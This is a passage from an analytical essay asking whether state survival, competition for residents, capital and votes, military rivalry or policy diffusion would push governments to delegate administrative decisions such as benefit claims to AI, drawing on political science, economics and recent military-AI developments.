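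More importantly, a growing state does not take over decisions from the states it outgrows. A retailer that doubles its sales sets prices for customers who used to shop elsewhere. But when China's economy doubled, China did not take over any of the Portuguese tax office's work. An average of state practice weighted by output would move towards Chinese practice even if no government had changed anything.

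For administrative decisions, weighting states by the number of people they govern makes more sense. A state's share of the world's population depends mostly on births and deaths, which have little to do with how well its government works. Africa's share, for example, has risen from 9% in 1950 to over 18%. If rich countries with ageing populations delegate to AI first, as seems likely, faster population growth elsewhere would slightly reduce the share of people whose government delegates.

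A state can also grow by taking territory, as was common for a time, and then it does govern more people. Lake and O'Mahony (2004), in *The Incredible Shrinking State*, report that the average size of states nearly doubled between 1816 and 1876, but then shrank over the twentieth century. No single explanation they test, such as economies of scale in government or openness to trade, fully explains the trend. Müller-Crepon, Girardin and Cederman (2023), in *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size*, emphasise nationalism, which has both joined territories and broken states apart, though the second effect has been stronger.

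This history fits badly with a model of selection in which practices spread because the states that use them expand. The number of states increased greatly because empires broke up, and many former colonies kept the empire's courts, civil service rules and tax laws. French administrative law came to be used in many more independent states because the French empire fell apart.

New states could in principle spread AI as new firms do, by starting out with it. But almost no new states appear now. The newest member of the United Nations, South Sudan, joined in 2011. When states end, they now mostly do so by agreement. *what's the difference?* (2022) quotes Fazal's observation that voluntary unifications, such as those of Germany and Yemen, and voluntary dissolutions, such as that of Czechoslovakia, far outnumber violent state deaths. German unification did replace one administration with another,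 because the former East Germany adopted West German law and institutions in 1990. But the two states that succeeded Czechoslovakia mostly kept its laws.

### Do states survive because they adapt?

A low death rate could also mean that states respond to danger before it destroys them. If every shop on a street immediately copied the best one, very few would close, even though their owners were under pressure. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz compared the international system to a market and expected states to imitate their most successful rivals or suffer for failing to.

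If states survived mainly because they adapted, those that failed to adapt should die more often, and since 1945 they generally have not. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for more than thirty years and concentrated on enriching himself. He lost power in 1997, but the state survived under a new name. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's argument that when borders are secure, the leaders of weak states don't have to defend those borders.

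Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and for years no authority ran most of the country. Lemke counts this as the death of a state, but Fazal's definition does not, because no other state took control of Somalia's foreign policy, and Somalia remained a member of the United Nations. Somaliland, in the north, has run its own territory with a working administration since 1991 but has received almost no diplomatic recognition. If performance decided which states survived, Somaliland should have gained recognition and Somalia should have lost it.

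The objection is more convincing for the period before 1945. Siam, now Thailand, reorganised its administration on European lines in the 1890s and stayed independent while its neighbours became colonies. It was also a convenient buffer between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave the centre of the country alone. We can't tell from one case whether the reforms or the agreement kept Siam independent.

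Even if adaptation did save Siam, its government changed its own practice. How strongly such fear influences a government today depends on whether its leaders think the state could die. Most have had little reason to think so since 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to an international norm against conquest. She warns that the norm could fail, and that states bordering great powers would then face the highest risk.

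## Does competition for residents, capital and votes take the place of bankruptcy?

Poor administration rarely ends a state, but it could still drive away residents and investors, or lead voters to remove the people in office. If this happened mainly to states that kept human officials in charge, it might spread delegation to AI much as bankruptcy can spread a practice among firms.

### A monopoly over one territory

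Suppose a woman in Lyon has waited nine months for a decision on her disability claim. A Belgian office might decide such claims in a week, but it can't decide hers, because only the French state can award a French benefit, assess her French taxes or, if she is a foreigner, grant her a French residence permit. To use the Belgian office she would have to move to Belgium, and probably live or work there for some time before she qualified for anything.

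A firm with a local monopoly may still treat its customers well if it fears that a competitor will open nearby. States have much less to fear, since existing states already claim practically all habitable land. Friedman and Taylor (2011), in *Entry Barriers and Innovation in the Market for Governance*, argue that this makes government less inventive than business. (Both worked at the Seasteading Institute, which wants to found new communities at sea, so they had an interest in the conclusion.) Any organisation settles into routines as it ages, and people who benefit from the existing arrangements resist change. In most industries, new firms without those habits make up for this inertia. Inertia is usually worse in governments because interest groups can block reforms, and there are almost no new states to make up for it.

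Their evidence is the history of voting rights in the United States. Vermont, which declared independence in 1777, let men vote without owning property. The Wyoming Territory, which had about six men for every woman, gave women the vote in 1869, partly to attract more women. The original states generally moved more slowly, and North Carolina kept a property qualification until 1856. But nearly all the new states that joined the union before 1870 barred black men from voting.

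This evidence is about who invents new ways of governing, not who adopts them. Friedman and Taylor acknowledge Jack Walker's 1969 finding that large industrial states, many of them among the oldest, adopted policies new to them more readily than other states did. The lack of new states might therefore delay the first radical uses of AI in government without much delaying their spread.

### Residents who move

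The best-known theory of competition between governments comes from the economist Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). In it, a city resident who is about to move to the suburbs compares towns by their schools, parks, policing and taxes. Each town has a fixed pattern of taxes and spending, which it does not adjust to what people want, and people move to the town whose pattern they prefer. The economic system in effect "adopts" the towns that attract the right number of residents. Tiebout borrowed that idea from Alchian, so his model is a selection argument about government.

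The model needs strong assumptions. People must be free to move, know what every town offers, and have many towns to choose from. Their jobs can't tie them to a place, so Tiebout supposes that everyone lives on dividends. One town's services must not affect its neighbours. Each town has an ideal size, set by something it can't expand, such as a beach, and stops seeking residents once it reaches that size. Tiebout was writing about local government and thought the argument applied to American states "with less force".

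It applies even less well to countries. About 96% of the world's people live in the country where they were born, and those who want to leave usually need another state's permission. Pressure from the few who do move may not help those who stay. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that competition depends on a well-informed minority who shop around, and that everyone else benefits from the pressure they create. This works in a supermarket because careful and careless shoppers pay the same prices. But a state can serve its mobile residents separately, for instance by giving software engineers a fast visa service without shortening the queue for disability benefits.

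Even within one country, people's freedom to move between towns disciplines governments less than Tiebout hoped. In 1969 Wallace Oates found that houses cost more, other things being equal, where local services were better and taxes lower, so people evidently do consider local government when they choose where to live. Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar replied in 1974 that in a fully competitive market the higher prices would not last, because someone would found another town just as good. Nechyba (2007), in *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States*, thinks both sides were right. People do move to towns they prefer, but land is fixed and new towns can't easily appear, so competition never fully removes the higher prices.

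Suppose a town's administration wastes $500 per household every year, and buyers discount future costs at 5% a year. A house there will sell for about $500/0.05 = $10,000 less than the same house in a well-run town. The lower price compensates the buyer for the waste, so the town stays full. The loss falls on whoever owned the house when the waste became known, who can't escape it by selling. That owner does have a reason to vote for a better administration, but this is pressure from voters rather than from competition for residents.

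Competition for residents can also work against good administration. In *Dynamics of Diffusion*, a study of how policies spread among American states, John Donahue notes that states would rather not have residents who need more in services than they pay in taxes. A faster benefits office would mostly attract such residents, so a government that cared only about this competition might prefer to leave the office slow.

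### Capital that moves

Companies can move their investments more easily than most people can move their homes, and governments seem to respond to this. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 24% in the mid-2020s, and economists commonly cite competition for investment as one of the main reasons.

But governments can agree to compete less. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, although in 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of it. Firms that agreed on a minimum price would be breaking the law in most countries.

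Governments' responses to one another are hard to measure, because neighbours' taxes may rise together for another reason, such as a recession that hits them all. Lyytikäinen (2011), in *Tax competition among local governments*, addressed this problem by studying a reform in Finland, where municipalities choose their property tax rates within national limits. In 2000 the central government raised the lower limits, which forced some municipalities to increase their rates. If municipalities responded to their neighbours, those next door should have changed their rates too, but Lyytikäinen found no sign that they did.

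Earlier studies, mostly of other countries, typically found that when neighbours raised their rates by one percentage point, a municipality raised its own by about 0.4 points. Lyytikäinen's comparisons suggest that the usual statistical methods exaggerate this response. However, the Finnish result may understate the response elsewhere. Finland redistributes revenue between municipalities, and the richer ones gave up about 60% of any extra revenue from attracting more business, so they had less to compete for.

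Tax rates are the easiest thing for governments to compete on, because an investor can compare them at a glance and a legislature can change them in one vote. It is much harder for investors to see how an agency makes its decisions, and most of those decisions don't affect them. They care about building permits, customs and company tax, but a factory owner has little reason to care whether a caseworker or an AI system decides disability claims.

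Donahue offers some rough evidence on this. He rated 25 American state programmes that had won a Harvard innovation award between 1986 and 1994 on how much each mattered to competition between states. Washington State's reform of workers' compensation, which slowed the rise in employers' premiums, got the highest rating. Two programmes that replaced routine human work with machines got the lowest: Kentucky's switch from written court transcripts to videotape, and California's electronic kiosks for information and services.

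An assistant who did not know the ratings looked for evidence that other states had copied each programme. The correlation between the ratings and the evidence of copying was 0.04, so programmes that mattered to competition spread about as much as the rest. Donahue rightly calls this inconclusive, because there were only 25 prize-winning programmes and the ratings were subjective. But the low ratings for videotape and kiosks show that a state can automate part of its administration for reasons largely unrelated to attracting investment.

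### Votes

A voter who can't move can still vote against the government. But she may not know whether high taxes are the government's fault, since the cost of public services also depends on things it can't control. Yardstick competition, a term from the economics of regulation, is the pressure a government faces when voters compare its results with those of similar governments.

Timothy Besley and Anne Case applied the idea to elections in *Incumbent Behavior*, a 1992 working paper published as an article in 1995. In their model, good politicians charge voters what services cost, and bad ones add something for themselves. Voters see the tax but not the cost. Suppose services normally cost $1,000 per household but can cost $900 or $1,100, and bad politicians always add $100. A tax of $1,100 could then mean a good governor in an expensive year or a bad one in a normal year. But if the neighbouring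 state has the same costs and charges only $1,000, this can't be an expensive year, so the governor must be bad.

Yardstick competition removes some bad politicians, and others behave better because they expect this comparison. It can also backfire. In the version of the model where politicians choose how much to take, a bad governor who sees no realistic chance of re-election takes as much as possible before leaving.

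Besley and Case tested the model on American governors between 1960 and 1989, using detailed income tax data for 85 elections and broader data on income and sales taxes for 266. In both sets, governors were more likely to lose office after raising taxes, but a similar rise in neighbouring states roughly cancelled the effect. In the estimates that treat taxes and elections together, states also tended to raise their own taxes by about 7 to 15 cents for each dollar their neighbours added. The evidence is only suggestive, because in simpler estimates from the larger set the effect of neighbours' taxes on a governor's defeat was about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

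The results are also evidence that the pressure doesn't come mainly from residents moving away. If people who disliked a tax rise left, those who stayed would be more content and the governor would be safer, but Besley and Case found the opposite.

Later evidence is mixed. The lack of any response among Finnish municipalities is a problem for yardstick competition too, since their councils are elected and voters can easily look up tax rates. Mariana Lopes da Fonseca studied the introduction of a local business tax in Portugal and found that municipalities copied their neighbours at first, but that this faded. Politicians seemed to worry about elections, yet the tax had no electoral consequences, which may help explain why local business taxes spread in the long run.

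Benefit decisions are harder to compare than taxes. Lyytikäinen points out that Finnish voters had no common ratings of how efficiently municipalities provided services. Even if governments published waiting times, a voter who learned that claims took nine months at home and one month next door would not know whether AI, more caseworkers or simpler rules made the difference, and could reasonably demand any of the three.

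Elections remove people often enough for selection to work. Besley and Case report that in most of the even-year elections they studied, between 15% and 40% of the governors eligible for re-election lost. With a four-year term, that is about 4% to 10% a year, and the upper end is close to the closure rate of UK businesses. In this respect, governments resemble firms far more than states do.

Unlike a new firm, which brings its own staff and systems, a new government inherits those of its predecessor. When Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, the Department for Work and Pensions kept deciding claims with the same offices, employees and software. An American president can fill about 4,000 posts in a civilian workforce of more than two million. So if voters remove a government that refused to use AI, the benefits office will start delegating decisions to AI only if the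 new ministers choose to.

A new government may well choose to delegate decisions to AI if it thinks the old one lost because of slow services. But voters judge a government on hundreds of matters at once, and few voters have a disability claim. An election could just as easily bring in a party that promised to put people back in charge of decisions.

### Who wants to replace the receptionists?

An organisation without competitors might still automate because its owners or someone inside it wants the savings. Donahue compares this motive in firms and public agencies. He imagines a new voice-mail system that can do the work of 500 receptionists and save any organisation that installs it $10 million a year after costs.

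Suppose voice mail would save an organisation $10 million a year. A sole owner would gain the full amount and have a strong reason to install it. If the organisation is a company with 10,000 equal shareholders, each gains $1,000 a year. None of them would campaign for voice mail, but they expect the managers to look after their money, so the company will probably install it. If the organisation is the Social Security Administration, which runs America's public pensions and disability benefits, the saving is about three cents per American, and hardly anyone will notice whether the agency installs voice mail.

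If a public agency replaces its receptionists with voice mail, the receptionists will defend their jobs, advocates for the elderly will say that their members find voice mail confusing, and the landlord who rents out the receptionists' offices may object. A company faces some of the same complaints but can ignore most of them. Donahue says that public bodies answer to more people on more matters than firms do. He does not assume that public managers are less able or less keen on new ideas.

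The three cents may be a little misleading, however. If a company had 300 million shareholders, each would also gain about three cents, and its managers would probably still install the system. It matters more that shareholders judge managers mainly by profit, which rises by $10 million whoever owns the shares. There is no single number by which to judge the head of an agency. The legislature may even cut her budget by the amount she saves, and she will certainly get the complaints.

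The example explains why public agencies lack a steady motive to automate, but it doesn't show that they won't. In 2025 the Social Security Administration announced plans to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000, and it expanded its use of an AI agent to answer calls to its national telephone line. The pressure came from a new administration that was determined to shrink the federal workforce and willing to put up with the objections, not from clients leaving for a competitor. A government with different priorities could hire people to answer the telephones again.

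### Where states do have customers

In a few areas, people can choose which state serves them. Companies can register in one place and do business in another, shipowners can choose a flag, and the parties to a contract can choose a court. Estonia offers foreigners "e-residency", a digital identity that lets them run an Estonian company from abroad. Some countries, including St Kitts and Nevis, sell citizenship. If competition drives automation, automation should be most advanced in these areas.

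These customers can change a state's behaviour quickly. In one of Donahue's examples, New Jersey legalised casinos in Atlantic City in the late 1970s, and residents of other states spent their money there. By 1994 every state except Hawaii and Utah had legalised some form of gambling. Delaware, which earns a large part of its budget from company registrations, rewrote parts of its company law in 2025 after Tesla and several other firms had moved their registration elsewhere or threatened to. In both cases, states changed the laws they offered these customers, which need not affect how much officials delegate.

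Customers pay for speed. Delaware will process some company filings within an hour for an extra $1,000, and in 2016 St Kitts and Nevis began offering citizenship decisions within 60 days to applicants who paid more. Software can help provide this speed, but so can extra staff. Some customers also want more human attention. The Singapore International Commercial Court, which opened in 2015, attracts foreign companies partly through its panel of eminent judges from several countries. In 2023, under pressure from the United States, the Caribbean states that sell citizenship agreed to interview every applicant, which brought more human review to a service that had been competing on speed.

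Agencies with no competitors have often automated early. Denmark began sending taxpayers pre-filled returns in 1988. Estonians could file their taxes online from 2000, 14 years before the country launched e-residency and began selling foreigners a system it had built for its own people. These cases are far from a proper comparison, which would follow similar tasks in competitive and monopoly services over the same years, but they show that administration can become highly automated without competition for customers.

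Special economic zones, where a state applies different rules to attract business, are the nearest thing to a new state entering the market. But they exist only as long as the host state allows them, so the host faces much less competition from them than a firm faces from a new rival it cannot close. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that let private investors run zones with their own courts and regulations. Its congress repealed the law in 2022, and its supreme court ruled in 2024 that the zones were unconstitutional.

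### The discipline of the budget

A defender of the evolutionary argument might say that governments don't need competitors, because they can't spend without limit. Pensions and health care for ageing populations are becoming more expensive, voters resist higher taxes, and investors can refuse to lend. In September 2022, investors sold British government bonds after Prime Minister Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Truss resigned the following month.

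This pressure could become strong enough to change the way many agencies work. But it acts on the budget as a whole, and a finance minister can meet a shortfall by raising taxes, borrowing more, cutting benefits or letting waiting times grow. Most firms would lose their customers if they made them wait nine months, but a benefits office that does so may save money because some claimants give up.

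Administration also accounts for only about 0.5% of spending on America's Social Security pensions and disability benefits. If AI halved that cost, the programme would save about one dollar in every 400 it spends. A government that wanted large savings would find them in the benefits themselves, so it might be more interested in an AI system that refused more claims than in one that processed them cheaply.

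Australia has already tried something similar with much simpler software. In 2016 its government greatly expanded a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to save money. The scheme compared welfare payments with averaged annual income and sent people demands for repayment with little human review. The averages were often wrong for people whose earnings varied during the year. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later repaid more than A$700 million. A company that sent false bills to so many customers would probably have lost a large share of them long before a court intervened.

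## Is war or military rivalry the exception?

An army can end a state, which voters, investors and creditors can rarely do. If natural selection works on states at all, its effects should be clearest in the history of war.

### War and the European state

Kenneth Waltz's comparison of states with firms, in his 1979 book, is the most general version of the argument. Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, describes the comparison as an often overlooked part of the book. It supports only limited predictions. Waltz (1996), in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, explains that the relevant comparison is with an oligopoly, whose few large firms have room to manoeuvre, so economists can't say for certain what they will do. In a market with thousands of small firms, by contrast, each has to do what the market requires or close. Waltz adds that his theory can explain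 a state's behaviour only when external pressure dominates its internal disposition, "which seldom happens".

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state and the state made war". In his account, a king who wanted a larger army needed money, so he appointed tax collectors, who needed records and a treasury. This administration let him raise a still larger army, and his neighbours had to keep up or risk losing territory. The account fits western Europe best, from roughly 1500 to the Napoleonic Wars, when armies became much larger and more expensive.

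In Tilly's account, rulers who expected war changed their own administrations, and conquest removed some of those who did not. *Overview*, the opening chapter of Luis Schenoni's book *Bringing War Back In*, defends the importance of war but rejects the idea that war works by eliminating states. In 1864 Paraguay had a more capable state than its neighbours. It mobilised more heavily than they did but still lost to Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay in what was arguably the deadliest international war between 1815 and 1914. Paraguay survived, and its administration fell behind Argentina's only over the following decades.

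Schenoni points out that weak states often win wars, so victory is a poor test of how well a state is run. He thinks the outcome matters because victory strengthens the politicians and officials who built the wartime state, and defeat discredits them. If he is right, a war could make delegation to AI popular or unpopular depending on whether the side that delegated more won, even if AI had little effect on the outcome.

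The best evidence of one type of state replacing others comes from *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt 1994). Around 1300, three types of organisation were competing for the wealth of long-distance trade: territorial states such as France, city-states such as Venice, and leagues of towns such as the Hansa in northern Germany. By about 1650 the territorial state had won, although some city-states lasted until Napoleon.

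Military strength alone does not explain this result. In the mid-fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland possessions had 60% more revenue than France. No single defeat ended the Hansa, and tiny German principalities survived into the nineteenth century. Spruyt gives more weight to a sovereign's power to overrule his towns. A sovereign could impose a common coinage and common weights, which helped trade and eventually paid for armies, and he could make promises to foreigners on behalf of all his subjects.

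The Hansa could do neither reliably. When English negotiators asked for a list of its member towns, to know which ships were entitled to its privileges, the league refused. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes would not recognise the league, though they let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as separate cities. Meanwhile, some towns left the league for the protection of territorial rulers, and German princes copied the administrative methods of territorial states.

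So even in this case, which took about 350 years, competition worked alongside recognition and copying. The rivals were also different types of organisation. Two modern states that differ only in who decides benefit claims are both territorial states, and neither has any reason to refuse to deal with the other.

### Fear of defeat

The threat of war can change how states work without eliminating any of them. Suppose a government believes that it faces a 2% chance of war each year, that defeat would cost it $500 billion, and that organising its army as its rival does would cut its chance of losing a war by ten percentage points. Adopting the rival's method is then worth up to $1 billion a year (0.02 × 0.10 × $500 billion). If the method costs less than that, the government should adopt it now, even though war may be decades away and the state might well survive a defeat.

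Every government can make this calculation in the same year, so the method can spread quickly even if states rarely die out. But the inputs are guesses, and a frightened government may overestimate them. If its rival then improves too, the government loses its advantage and still has the drawbacks.

South America's armies are a good example of copying under threat. *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (Resende-Santos, 2007) attributes the building of modern armies on European models in Argentina, Brazil and Chile to competition between states. Chile began copying the Prussian army on a large scale in 1886, when it appointed a Prussian captain, Emil Körner. No defeat had forced it to change, since it had recently beaten Peru and Bolivia, but that war had exposed poor planning and training, and Chile's leaders feared another war, with Argentina.

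Success in battle influenced which foreign armies states chose as models. Chile hired French instructors in 1858 but turned to Germany after Prussia defeated France in 1871. Brazil hired a French mission in 1919, after France helped defeat Germany.

The Chileans also adopted the Prussian spiked helmet and parade step, which would not have helped them repel an Argentine invasion. *The grand illusion*, a history of the German training of Chile's army, argues that the Prussian appearance hid an army that was badly fed, poorly equipped and corrupt. Some of the German trainers made money from arms sales and land deals.

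Chile's fear of Argentina may have been sincere despite the helmets. A general who can't tell which part of the Prussian system wins battles may copy all of it, just as Alchian's managers copy whatever successful firms have in common. But an army that cared only about winning would have fed its soldiers properly, so prestige and private profit probably mattered too. According to *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America*, governments also wanted stronger armies against revolts at home, and an export boom gave them the money. Rivalry helps explain why Chile reformed its army, but explains much less about what it copied.

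*Prussianizing Latin American Militaries* (2009), a Far Outliers blog post about a review of Resende-Santos's book, reports that the reforms also weakened civilian authority over the military in the long run. The civilian governments behind the reforms can hardly have wanted this. In 1924, Chilean officers drove President Arturo Alessandri from office.

### What conquest favours

Even if conquest determined which states survived, it might favour very different practices from those that succeed in a market. A firm has to offer its customers something they will pay for, but a conqueror doesn't need the consent of the people it takes over.

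*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) models this with societies made up of officials and producers. Officials decide how much state power to build, such as soldiers and police, and producers then decide how hard to work. Officials want power mainly because it helps them collect taxes, which they can spend on themselves. The number $\chi$ measures how freely a society's institutions let officials use power this way. At $\chi = 0$, people can block every tax demand in court, and at $\chi = 1$, tax collectors can take what they want at gunpoint.

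In the simplest version, the tax rate is $k\chi a$, up to a maximum of 100%, where $a$ is the amount of state power and $k$ measures how effective tax collection is. Higher taxes discourage work, so output is $1 - k\chi a/(1-c)$, where $c$ is part of the cost of effort. The officials choose $a$ to maximise their revenue minus what they spend on power:

$$k\chi a\left(1-\frac{k\chi a}{1-c}\right)-a$$

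If $k\chi$ is greater than 1, the best choice is

$$a=\frac{(1-c)(k\chi-1)}{2k^2\chi^2}$$

which is largest when $k\chi = 2$. With $k = 4$ and $c = 0.2$, the results are as follows.

| Officials' freedom to use power (χ) | State power | Tax rate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.056 | 7% | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.075 | 30% | 0.63 |

*Output is 1.00 when there are no taxes.*

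When the courts are very strict, state power brings in so little revenue that officials build none. When there are no checks, a fairly small force can collect plenty, so officials don't need a large one. State power peaks in between, where taxes are already high and output is well below its maximum. Levine and Modica prove that the institutions that maximise state power are less restrained than those that maximise welfare, unless the public goods that state power provides are very valuable.

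Levine and Modica then let societies fight over land. If outside forces are weak, one society rules the whole area most of the time, and it tends to be the one with the most state power. Strong outsiders, safe behind a sea or a desert, prevent this and give weaker but better-governed societies a chance to last. Levine and Modica calculate that a single state ruled China for about 72% of the 2,234 years from 221 BCE. Continental Europe had no such state for most of the time after Rome fell, and they attribute this to interference from Scandinavia and later England. The pattern fits their model, but they chose whom to count as outsiders knowing how the history turned out. England is a questionable choice, because its kings held large parts of France for centuries.

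Although the model is not about AI, it suggests that war would favour uses of AI that make a state more powerful. A system that finds hidden income or tracks down people avoiding conscription could do so, while one that pays disability claims within a week would add little to the state's power. The model does not estimate how many years conquest would take to spread a practice.

AI could also make taxes easier to collect, which means a higher $k$. This could make a state more extractive without making it stronger. In the example, if $\chi$ is 0.5 and $k$ doubles from 4 to 8, the tax rate rises from 20% to 30%, but state power falls from 0.100 to 0.075.

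### Which decisions face an enemy?

An air-defence crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and the enemy will exploit any delay. Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their analysts can read, and a rival that processes its own faster may act first. In cyber operations, software can attack a network before its defenders notice. In each area, a government that insists on human decisions could quickly suffer for it.

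Governments also compete in industrial policy, for example to attract chip factories. But large subsidies involve few decisions, and a government that wants to decide faster can hire a few more officials. Pensions, permits and most court cases involve no foreign opponent. A hostile state might hack the French pension office's computers, which their security staff must guard against, but the officials who decide pension claims have no such opponent.

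Armed forces have delegated some decisions to machines for decades. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. In Ukraine, pilots of some drones pick the target, and the drone then steers itself on the final approach because enemy jamming often cuts the radio link.

Militaries have gone less far in delegating decisions about whom to attack, at least officially. The US military's Maven system combines satellite images, drone video and other data to suggest targets, and people are supposed to approve them. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its main Maven contract to about $1.3 billion, and NATO bought a version of the system. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027.

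However, human approval can be very quick. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target that an AI system had marked, compared with the 90 seconds per file that the imaginary caseworker with 300 files a day had. The Israeli army said that its analysts check every target independently.

Officials do cite rivalry to justify military AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and its chief AI officer spoke of maintaining a strategic advantage over adversaries. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, wrote in a strategy memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

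The next month Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither, but insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials may sincerely fear falling behind China, but talking about rivals also helps them get funding, so such talk is only weak evidence of why they want AI.

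### From the army to the tax office

Military need might still reshape civil administration, as it once reshaped taxation. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for war against France. Parliament abolished it in 1816 but restored it in 1842 to close a budget deficit, and Britain has had one ever since. During the Second World War, the United States extended its income tax from a few million people to more than 40 million and made employers deduct it from wages, which they still do.

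AI could spread in a similar way, and perhaps more easily than older military technology. A language model that summarises intelligence reports can also summarise medical records, whereas a Phalanx gun has no use in civilian administration. Palantir, the main company behind Maven, also sells software to England's National Health Service and to American immigration authorities. Armies have their own payrolls, hospitals and purchasing departments, so officials can try out AI there and then recommend it to the rest of the government.

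This is a good objection for the parts of the state that supply an army with money, people or information. Tax collection, border control and government purchasing could all come under pressure from military rivalry, even though their officials do not fight. The argument is much weaker for disability claims. Governments at war needed income tax to pay soldiers, but no army needs AI to decide who gets a disability benefit. A benefits office might buy the army's software because it is available and someone there likes it, but the state would not lose a war if the office declined.

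### Cheaper conquest

AI might also make conquest easier and so raise the death rate of states, but that rate has been very low since 1945 and would have to rise enormously for selection to matter within a few decades. For delegation to spread from 10% to 90% of states in 30 years, states that don't delegate would have to die at a rate of about 15% a year, or 7% if every conquered state adopted its conqueror's practice. Even at 7%, about 13 of the world's 200 or so states would disappear in the first year, roughly as many as Italian and German unification removed in twelve years.

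It isn't clear that AI would help attackers more than defenders. Cheap drones helped Ukraine hold off a much larger neighbour in the four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. Nuclear weapons would probably still deter attacks on the states that have them.

Coercion that leaves the weaker state in existence seems more likely than a series of conquests. A country with far better weapons could make another accept its software along with its military bases. The weaker state would change its practice but survive, so this would not be selection by elimination. If one state did conquer all the others, its leaders could keep or replace human officials as they liked, because they would have no rivals left to fear.

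### A handful of great powers

The equations for selection describe averages over many organisations, but only a few states are great powers. Suppose delegating to AI gives a state a 60% chance of winning a war against an otherwise equal rival that does not delegate. Over a thousand such wars, the states that delegate would almost certainly win most. But there might be only one such war, and the state that kept people in charge would have a 40% chance of winning it.

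A few governments can also agree on limits. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check that the other is complying, and a later leader could abandon the commitment. But the leaders of two rival powers still made this commitment about the decision where a mistake would do the most harm and where time may be shortest.

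## How do states copy one another's ways of delegating?

In the 1980s and 1990s, governments around the world handed over many decisions that ministers had long made. They let central banks set interest rates and independent regulators decide what telephone and electricity companies could charge. They also sold state-owned companies to private owners, who then decided what to produce and how many people to employ. Few states ceased to exist in those years, apart from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, so the elimination of states explains very little of this change. Governments changed their practice partly because they had similar problems and partly because they copied one another.

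### Four channels

Political scientists call this kind of influence policy diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), introducing a journal issue on the spread of free markets and democracy, define it as occurring when other countries' earlier choices systematically affect a government's decisions. They distinguish four channels: learning, competition, coercion and emulation.

Suppose a government is considering an independent electricity regulator, and five of its neighbours already have one. Through learning, ministers may conclude that a regulator would help at home too if investment in power stations rose in those countries. Through competition, the government may lose investment if it does nothing, because investors can now build in countries where a regulator protects them from sudden price cuts. Under coercion, a stronger party demands the change, for example when the International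 Monetary Fund makes a loan conditional on it. In emulation, ministers want a regulator because modern, respectable states have one, whether or not it would do any good.

Each channel should produce a different pattern of adoption. Simmons and colleagues expect competition to work mainly between countries that sell similar goods or have similar credit ratings, and only for policies that affect trade or investment fairly soon. Learning should make a policy spread faster after it has gone well elsewhere. Coercion should affect countries that depend on the stronger party, and only where that party wants the policy. Emulation should follow shared language, religion or history, or membership of the same professional networks, even without evidence that the policy works.

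Learning is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose ministers think there is a 20% chance that independent regulators attract investment. If regulators do, investment should rise in 70% of the countries that create one. If they don't, it will still rise in 40%, because economies often grow anyway. Of the five neighbours, four saw investment rise and one did not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that regulators work are now

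$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.4}\right)^4\times\frac{0.3}{0.6}\approx 1.17$$

which is a probability of about 54%. If the ministers overlook the one failure, the last factor drops out and the probability rises to 70%.

Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found this one-sided learning among rich countries that cut their public workforces in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Simmons and colleagues, governments responded strongly to evidence that smaller public sectors helped the economy and gave little weight to evidence that larger ones did. Economists had already defined downsizing as the solution, so governments were partly learning and partly emulating. Governments could learn about AI in the same way, particularly if agencies publicise the systems that work and quietly drop those that don't.

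Coercion is also harder to identify than it seems. James Vreeland has argued that governments often accept IMF loans because they want outside conditions imposed on them. A finance minister who already wants to privatise the railways can then blame the IMF for the decision. *Policy Diffusion*, an article on how governments react to decisions made elsewhere, distinguishes coercion from the other three channels, in which governments choose for themselves in light of others' choices.

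### The sociologists' version

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell drew up a similar list in 1983 for organisations of every kind. They described three pressures that make the hospitals, schools or companies in one field become alike, a tendency they called institutional isomorphism. Coercive pressure comes from organisations that others depend on, such as a government that funds hospitals, and from the expectations of society. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what to do imitate organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods at university and take them from one employer to the next.

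| Channel | What moves the government | Nearest pressure in DiMaggio and Powell |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Evidence that the practice worked elsewhere | Mimetic, when the evidence is thin |
| Competition | Fear of losing investment, trade or security | None |
| Coercion | The demands of a stronger party | Coercive |
| Emulation | The wish to do what is proper or modern | Mimetic and normative, and the part of coercive pressure that comes from social expectations |

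DiMaggio and Powell left competition off their list because they treated it as a separate process, which they thought mattered most where competition is free and open. They did not think it fully explained why modern organisations are alike.

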